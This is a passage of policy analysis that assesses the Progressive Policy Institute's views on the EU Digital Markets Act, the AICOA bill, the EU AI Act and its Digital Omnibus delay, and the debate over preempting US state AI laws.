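PPI has published little on the DMA itself. In a 2024 report, Moss calls European *ex ante* regulation "no panacea", but predicts in the same passage that the American approach to antitrust is "not likely to be effective" in such a fast-moving sector. Moss proposed an expert commission to find a policy that addresses both market power and innovation. At a panel discussion covered by Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, Mandel warned against following China in bringing technology companies under political control. He added that the debate neglected the values Europe and the United States share.

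PPI's most direct work on the DMA came in March 2026, while the Commission was reviewing the law. In *Can Japan's Approach to Platform Regulation Inform the EU's DMA Review?*, Fung and Mandel (2026) considered Japan's law on mobile software the closest comparison. They examined how Europe might adjust the DMA, a more modest question than whether it should have such a law at all. Japan is a limited guide because its law covers only smartphone software, such as operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, and so offers no lessons about online marketplaces or social networks. The law had also been fully in force for only about three months when the paper appeared.

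The Commission published its review of the DMA in April 2026. The review found the law "fit for purpose" and proposed no amendments, according to *The EU's Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting* (Howell, 2026), a critical article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The review also concluded that the law had already made digital markets fairer and easier to enter.

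According to the staff document behind the review, Alphabet, ByteDance and Microsoft introduced new choices about personal data. In April 2025 the Commission ruled that Meta broke the law by making users choose between letting it combine their data and paying for a subscription. Meta has appealed, and since January 2026 it has also offered an option with less personalised advertising. Businesses and other groups that the Commission consulted reported more use of some services that gatekeepers do not own, although some complained that enforcement was too slow or too weak.

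Howell's main criticism is that the review looked for benefits and neglected costs, such as delayed products and degraded services. This is fair, since the document has chapters on the law's contributions, scope and procedures but none on its costs, and the Commission was judging a law that it proposed and enforces. Howell also mentions a study that found a significant chilling effect on innovation. She is less convincing when she writes that the document includes no responses from gatekeepers and that the Commission does not seem to have consulted academic research. The document's list of sources includes data and annual compliance reports from gatekeepers, as well as academic studies of the DMA, though the Commission may have given them too little weight.

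The review is evidence that the DMA changed the conduct of large platforms and gave users choices that many of them took. It does little to settle Mandel's argument, because whether European companies have grown or been discouraged as a result is a separate question. The gatekeepers' duties had applied for just over two years, and the Commission says that some effects are not yet visible.

### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

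The closest American equivalent of the DMA is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA). An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2022, and senators from both parties introduced a revised one in June 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*, the bill would apply to platforms with average annual revenue of at least $175 billion that reach at least 34 percent of American users over the age of 12 or of subscriber households. It would bar them from unfairly favouring their own products, using business customers' private data to copy them, or locking users into default settings.

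These bans resemble the DMA's *ex ante* rules, but enforcement would work differently. Under AICOA, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general would have to sue in federal court, where the company could argue that its conduct did not "materially harm" competition. Satya Marar and Andrew Liu, who oppose the bill, consider this difference superficial. In *When rare bipartisanship threatens US tech leadership* (Washington Examiner, 2026), they point out that the bill counts any risk to competition that is more than trivial as material harm. The bill also requires a company to prove its other defences by "clear and convincing evidence". It is therefore closer to ordinary antitrust law than the DMA is, but it makes a lawsuit considerably harder for the company to win.

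PPI opposed both versions, mainly with arguments about American law and consumers. *What Does the American Innovation and Choice Online Act Mean for Consumers* (Mandel, 2022), which Mandel wrote with an economic consultant and a law professor, argued that the first bill's vague bans, heavy penalties and narrow defences would force companies to limit or redesign popular services such as Google Search and Amazon's two-day delivery. It also claimed that companies would need "regulatory pre-approval" for every new product. A Congressional Research Service analysis, *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S. 2992)* (Sykes, 2022), describes the bill differently. Under its account, a company facing enforcement could rebut the case by showing an absence of harm to competition, or defend its conduct on grounds of privacy, security or the working of the platform. A cautious company might seek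 reassurance before launching a product, but that is different from needing permission.

Moss (2026), in *The Unpopular Reintroduction of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, attacked the revised bill mainly for its priorities, arguing that enforcing it would take scarce staff away from food, healthcare and housing, where a lack of competition raises the prices voters care about most. The concern is reasonable, but Moss did not estimate how many staff the bill would require. Moss barely discussed Europe, remarking only that digital regulation there remains controversial.

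Moss also argued that a list of banned practices would soon be out of date, leaving businesses to wait while Congress debated amendments. In 2022 Mandel had complained that the bans were too vague. Both risks are real, but a bill can hardly make its bans specific enough to prevent uncertainty without making them more likely to become outdated. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a civil liberties group that supports AICOA, thinks the revisions have generally improved the bill.

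Moss also claims that the new thresholds could cover "a vast number of companies", including some in healthcare and banking. Only a few dozen companies in the world have revenue of $175 billion, and most do not run an online platform that reaches a third of Americans. Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026), which is also hostile to the bill, names just five: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Inflation and growth could add others, but Moss does not name any.

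Moss's most substantial objection is that judges would have to rule within a year on highly technical questions about how platforms work, which Moss thinks only a specialised regulator could do well. The bill also leaves unclear how its remedies would fit with those under existing antitrust law. The objection about judges, however, supports the European approach, because the DMA gives the job to a regulator with technical staff and powers to monitor compliance.

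Moss now maintains that existing antitrust law works well in the digital sector, citing the cases against Google, Apple and Meta. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 report's complaint that antitrust moves too slowly. Important court decisions since then could explain a change of mind. But Moss also argues that a one-year deadline is unrealistic because the Google search case, filed in 2020, is still unresolved, and that delay supports the earlier complaint equally well.

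The revised AICOA is the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), S. 4746. It went to the Judiciary Committee on 10 June 2026, and no vote has been reported since. Its lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, chairs that committee, but Moss counts far fewer co-sponsors than the first version had. In California, a state Senate committee declined in April to advance a similar bill, SB 1074. Coniglio and colleagues report in their letter that policymakers there referred to Europe's experience with the DMA. AICOA and the SECURE Data Act will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

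## The AI Act and the AI laws of American states

PPI has written little about the AI Act, and what it has written is mild. Its fullest description dates from 2023, when the act was still a proposal. Its main report on AI regulation since then is about American states and hardly mentions Europe.

### The 2023 overview

The Progressive Policy Institute published *An Overview of Global AI Regulation and What’s Next* on 8 March 2023 without naming an author. PPI divided the Commission's proposal into three categories: unacceptable risks, high risks, and applications the law did not explicitly ban. It wrote that the act would prohibit AI in "critical services that could threaten livelihoods or encourage destructive behavior", but allow it in sensitive sectors such as health after the strictest checks by regulators. This is inaccurate, because the proposal treated AI in critical services such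 as water and electricity as high-risk but legal, and providers of many high-risk systems would check their own compliance.

PPI's main complaint was that the act was too broad. It objected that the definition of AI included logic tools and other software that many people would not call AI. That was a fair criticism of the draft, but the final law has a narrower definition, based on one from the OECD. Laura Caroli explains the change in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude basic data processing and simple prediction systems, and some Europeans now find the definition too narrow. PPI also wrote that the act regulates "all automated technology rather than specific areas of concern". This seems inconsistent with PPI's own account of the risk categories,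 since the heaviest duties apply only to particular uses.

The overview compared the EU with Canada, whose government had proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. Like the EU's AI Act, the Canadian bill sorted systems by risk, but it banned none of them. Developers of high-risk systems would instead write their own plans to reduce risks and avoid discrimination. The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. In the United States, federal guidance was voluntary, and binding rules came from states and cities. New York City, for example, had a law against AI bias in hiring. PPI called this focus on specific uses a break from the EU model.

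PPI's recommendations were modest. It said there was "no question that some regulation is needed", and it advised legislators to concentrate on "legitimate harms to consumers" and to watch how stricter regimes affect innovation. It did not urge Americans to reject the European approach, and it offered no evidence that the approach harmed innovation, an effect nobody could have measured before the law existed.

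### Fung's three-year pause

Two years later, PPI's *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (Fung, 2025) proposed that Congress pause state AI regulation for three years while it wrote a national law. The word "targeted" suggests exemptions, but Fung lists none, so it is unclear whether the pause would have covered, for instance, California's laws on deepfakes, which Fung includes among the state's "slew" of separate AI bills.

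Fung's first argument is that state rules conflict. State lawmakers introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024, and by spring 2025, 26 states had passed laws on subjects from healthcare to elections. The main example is California's requirement that AI companies put invisible watermarks in the content their systems generate. Fung cites critics who say that watermarks are costly, error-prone and easy to bypass, and that the rules omit some AI systems, which puts OpenAI, Google and Microsoft at a disadvantage. These objections concern one state's law, and Fung does not name two state AI laws that a company would struggle to obey at the same time.

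The evidence on costs comes from privacy law. Fung cites a 2022 ITIF estimate that compliance would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including over $200 billion for small businesses, if all 50 states passed comprehensive privacy laws. Only 20 states had done so when Fung wrote. The estimate is about $100 billion a year, or roughly a third of one percent of American GDP, and does not cover AI rules. Fung argues that companies cannot simply follow the strictest privacy law everywhere, because states differ on consent for sensitive data, tools for opting out and whether people can sue. The first two differences can require separate compliance work, while a right to sue mostly changes what a company risks by breaking the rules.

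Fung's political argument is stronger. When Congress considered the ADPPA in 2022, only five states had comprehensive privacy laws, but Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected that the bill would weaken protections in states with stricter laws, and it never reached a vote in the full House. By May 2024, 18 states had such laws, and a second bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, did not get out of committee. Fung concludes that each new state law gives members of Congress another local approach to defend. The history supports this, but it also shows that one large state can be enough to obstruct a federal bill, so a pause in 2025 might already have come too late.

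Fung also writes that no state had yet passed comprehensive AI regulation, which put Congress ahead of where it had been on privacy. But Colorado's governor had signed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024. Although it had not taken effect, it was the American law closest to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so any argument about states following Europe would have to start with it.

Fung does not weigh one drawback of the pause. One complaint about state privacy laws is that they leave people in other states unprotected. A moratorium without exemptions would have left people everywhere without new state protection until Congress acted, and Congress had already failed twice to legislate on privacy. Fung argues that a three-year deadline would give federal lawmakers "time and a strong incentive" to agree. Fung wants the eventual law to provide transparency, freedom to experiment,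 competition and safeguards against abuse, and to settle questions such as legal liability and copyright, but does not say how it should settle them.

Fung barely discusses Europe and names the AI Act only once, as an example of the international policy that, along with public concern, prompted state lawmakers to act. Fung gives no evidence about the act's costs or effects, and the foreign competitor Fung worries about is China. The only other comparison with foreign regulation favors other countries, as Fung regrets that the United States "now lags its global peers in privacy protections".

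### What happened to the moratorium

House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, which passed the House in May 2025. PPI hoped "the idea of a moratorium" would survive, but Fung considered ten years far too long for a technology changing this quickly, since serious harms could emerge with no remedy if Congress failed to legislate. PPI also thought Congress should not use the budget process, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, for a policy unrelated to the budget.

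The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, as Joseph Dunne of George Washington University recounts in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Some of the 99 probably supported the moratorium but had given up on it, so the vote exaggerates the opposition. Still, opposition evidently went well beyond senators whose states had AI laws to protect.

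President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal funds from some states and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law covering seven areas, including child protection, free speech and preemption, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus, after the moratorium failed, that Congress should preempt state laws only if it also passes a national framework. Fung had proposed preempting state laws before passing a framework.

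In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). PPI had suggested the same length, but there is no sign that the number came from PPI. The draft would also set federal safety rules immediately. Because it focuses on development, it seems narrower than Fung's pause, which also covered how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

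Preemption still divides Democrats. *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) draws on conversations from the campaign trail to compare preemption with the North American trade agreement of the 1990s, which many workers blame for lost jobs. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a commentary by a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, warns Congress not to let the dispute over preemption derail the rest of the framework. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers an event at the start of December where a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over the question.

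PPI seems to have published nothing in 2026 on preemption or the AI Act. Its recent AI work has dealt with data centres, robotics and labour statistics. In August it appointed Astri Kimball Van Dyke as senior fellow for AI policy, to work in the office of Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat (O'Keefe 2026, *PPI Names Astri Kimball Van Dyke Senior Fellow for Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Van Dyke's job is to help Congress build the technical knowledge to support and regulate AI. Van Dyke previously ran Google's global competition policy team (Miller Center, *Astri Kimball Van Dyke*). The appointment adds to PPI's ties with Google, one of its donors, but is not evidence of PPI's current view of preemption.

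### Are American states copying Brussels?

Fung's remark about the AI Act's influence is a mild version of a common criticism. In 2025 the R Street Institute, a Republican-leaning think tank, said more harshly that Virginia's HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI, built on the EU's "failed regulatory model". Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill that March. Caroli's article for CSIS compares the bill with the AI Act in detail.

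Virginia's drafters borrowed from Europe. Their bill lists the same four conditions as the AI Act under which a system does not count as high-risk, for example when it performs only "a narrow procedural task". Its rules on labelling AI-generated content also follow the AI Act closely, including in their treatment of artistic works. The bill's central idea, a decision with a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person, resembles a phrase in the GDPR. The bill and the AI Act also define AI similarly, but both definitions come from the OECD.

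The Virginia bill would have imposed much lighter duties than the AI Act. The AI Act regulates each high-risk system as a product, so a company with ten such systems must make all ten meet technical requirements, such as those for logging, data quality and accuracy. The Virginia bill would have regulated only the companies. Caroli counts nine requirements for the system and ten for its provider under the AI Act, compared with two for developers under the Virginia bill. The bill also exempted 19 further kinds of system, including video games and antivirus software. Its fines ran from $1,000 to $10,000 for a wilful violation, against millions of euros under the AI Act.

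R Street was therefore right about some of the wording but wrong about the burden. Virginia's bill did have two faults that came from departing from the European text. Caroli finds that it might have regulated too much in one respect, because its definition of AI left out the OECD's language on autonomy and so could have covered decades-old software that the AI Act excludes. The bill also gave more duties to organisations using AI than to developers, and many of those users would be schools or small firms.

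Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's law, which resembles the Virginia bill, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and the court blocked enforcement three days later, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. By June the legislature had advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected the governor to sign.

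Newer state laws instead target frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems. California's SB 53 requires developers of these models to publish safety information. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports and creates an oversight office, and an Illinois law signed in July 2026 adds independent third-party audits. Dunne argues that the three laws, which share definitions and core duties, pull American regulation towards the EU model. He sees the same pattern in the Great American AI Act, which, like the EU's AI Act, requires safety checks before release and reports of serious incidents afterwards. He considers the American draft more onerous because it requires an outside assessment, while the EU lets manufacturers declare their own compliance. But he is comparing rules for a few frontier developers with the EU's rules for high-risk products, which cover far more companies.

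CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, another comparison by Caroli, agrees that the methods are converging. American and European rules both call for frontier developers to assess and reduce risks, write a safety framework and publish at least part of it. Their scope still differs greatly. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations by companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The AI Act's strictest tier starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and has no revenue test. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen more between the two. The state laws also define catastrophe by thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU requires reports of serious harm to even one person and includes violations of fundamental rights.

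Caroli doubts that this convergence is a "Brussels effect", Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a computing threshold that most state bills still use, and EU negotiators treated it as a benchmark for their own. Many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners then took part on both sides of the Atlantic. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further than Europeans were willing to go, with a shutdown requirement and duties for data-centre operators.

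The frontier laws also complicate Fung's case. Three large states wrote compatible rules without federal help, and Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the GDPR. Obernolte and Trahan then drew on those rules for their federal draft. A three-year pause beginning in 2025 would have blocked the state laws they drew on. Fung's worry is still reasonable for other uses of AI, since states passed almost 150 AI laws in 2025 alone, most of them unrelated to frontier models.

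### The Digital Omnibus

While American states were adding rules, the EU postponed some of its own. Legislators separated the AI part of the Digital Omnibus from the rest to pass it before the main high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It came into force on 27 July.

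*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a guide by the law firm White & Case, sets out the changes. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. Small and mid-sized companies get simpler paperwork. Machinery no longer falls directly under the act's high-risk rules, and a system that only assists users or improves performance is less likely to count as a safety component. Companies no longer have to ensure their staff's knowledge of AI, but they must support it.

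Other changes make the AI Act stricter. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the bans took effect in December 2026. It also extends the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The duties for providers of those models stay in place. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause.

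The rest of the package, which would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies, cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on it. On 21 October, the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but make it easier to train AI on such data. Campaigners call the training provision a blanket permission. Two weeks before the Council's announcement, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement.

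### What the delay says about the law

The official reasons for the delay give PPI some support. Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in *Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement of the Council's approval on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The announcement also cites Draghi's report. European governments now share the worry about innovation that PPI expressed in 2023. This is evidence that political opinion has changed, but the delayed rules can so far have harmed innovation only through the cost of preparing for them.

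The delay also had a more practical cause. Companies that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply with the act, but the standards were not ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. This supports a criticism of *ex ante* rules that PPI did not make in its overview: legislators set a date for detailed duties before the standards for meeting them were ready. The delay gave firms that had waited another 16 months to comply, after others had already paid to prepare on time.

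If the AI Act's high-risk rules are badly designed, the Omnibus leaves most of the flaws in place. Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and wanted legislators to fix them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. White & Case's lawyers also expect the extension to make little difference to how much work companies must eventually do.

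Defenders of the act can point to the weakness of voluntary safety measures. Caroli's second CSIS study cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale threats such as bioterrorism. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, argues that companies should not "grade their own homework". In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Afterwards even the Trump administration briefly considered government review of models before release, but it settled for a voluntary scheme in June.

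This is a good argument for rules on frontier models, which the Omnibus left largely unchanged. It applies less to the rules for hiring software or credit scoring, where the case for regulation rests on protecting people from unfair decisions. Most of the delay falls on those rules. The standards bodies had published only one of the standards for those systems by October 2026.
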